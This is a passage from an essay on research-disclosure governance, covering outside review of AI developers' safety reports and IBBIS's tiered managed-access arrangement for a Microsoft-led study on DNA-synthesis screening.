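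The type of review should depend on whether the decision is routine. Using an existing list, as SecureBio does, can settle a routine redaction in an afternoon. Unusual cases should go to a committee that meets before the tests begin, when nobody yet knows whether the results will be embarrassing. Anthropic says it hopes to have outside reviews finished before its board and trust consider a report. That would take some time, but reviews finished after a decision can only influence later ones.

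There is also a trade-off between speed and independence. The quickest reviewers already know the company's systems, and are often its employees, its contractors or evaluators who hope to work with it again. An outsider has fewer conflicts of interest but may spend the first two weeks learning how the monitoring works. Anthropic's policy allows reviewers to take different sections according to their expertise, which should help. It would also help if several developers paid into a common fund that chose the reviewers, so that no evaluator depended on pleasing one client.

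### Managed access to a protein study

By 2025, it was possible to share sensitive details with only the right people, which nobody could arrange for the bird flu research in 2012. That October, *Science* published a study led by Microsoft researchers on the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers had found that AI protein-design tools could help some dangerous orders escape detection. They told the suppliers and software makers first, and worked with them on a patch before publishing.

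The patch improved detection imperfectly, so the full data and methods could still have helped an attacker. They could also help developers improve screening software. The researchers therefore published the findings and placed the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. *Science* agreed to the arrangement.

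A scientist who wants the material applies to IBBIS and explains who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Experts review the request. IBBIS has sorted the material into tiers by hazard, so an applicant may receive one part without the rest. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Under the arrangement, material can be released once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave money to support the work.

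This supplies most of what the American board lacked in December 2011: an institution to hold the details, a way to decide who qualifies to see them, and terms for the people who receive them. The delay was also more productive, because suppliers installed a patch while the protein researchers waited. During the bird flu delay, officials argued about publication.

Microsoft's funding creates a possible conflict of interest because a company might be slow to help its critics, though the conflict would be worse if Microsoft judged the applications itself. The bigger weakness is that a copied file can't be retrieved, even if the recipient signed a confidentiality agreement. Managed access suits material that is useful to a few hundred specialists and dangerous in the hands of a few people who would struggle to pass as specialists. It would be less effective against a state that could give an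 applicant a real laboratory and a good reason for asking.

The gatekeeper may also exclude honest scientists whose institutions are poor or little known. Publishing yearly figures on requests, refusals and waiting times by country would let outsiders judge how fairly the gatekeeper works without revealing anything about the proteins.
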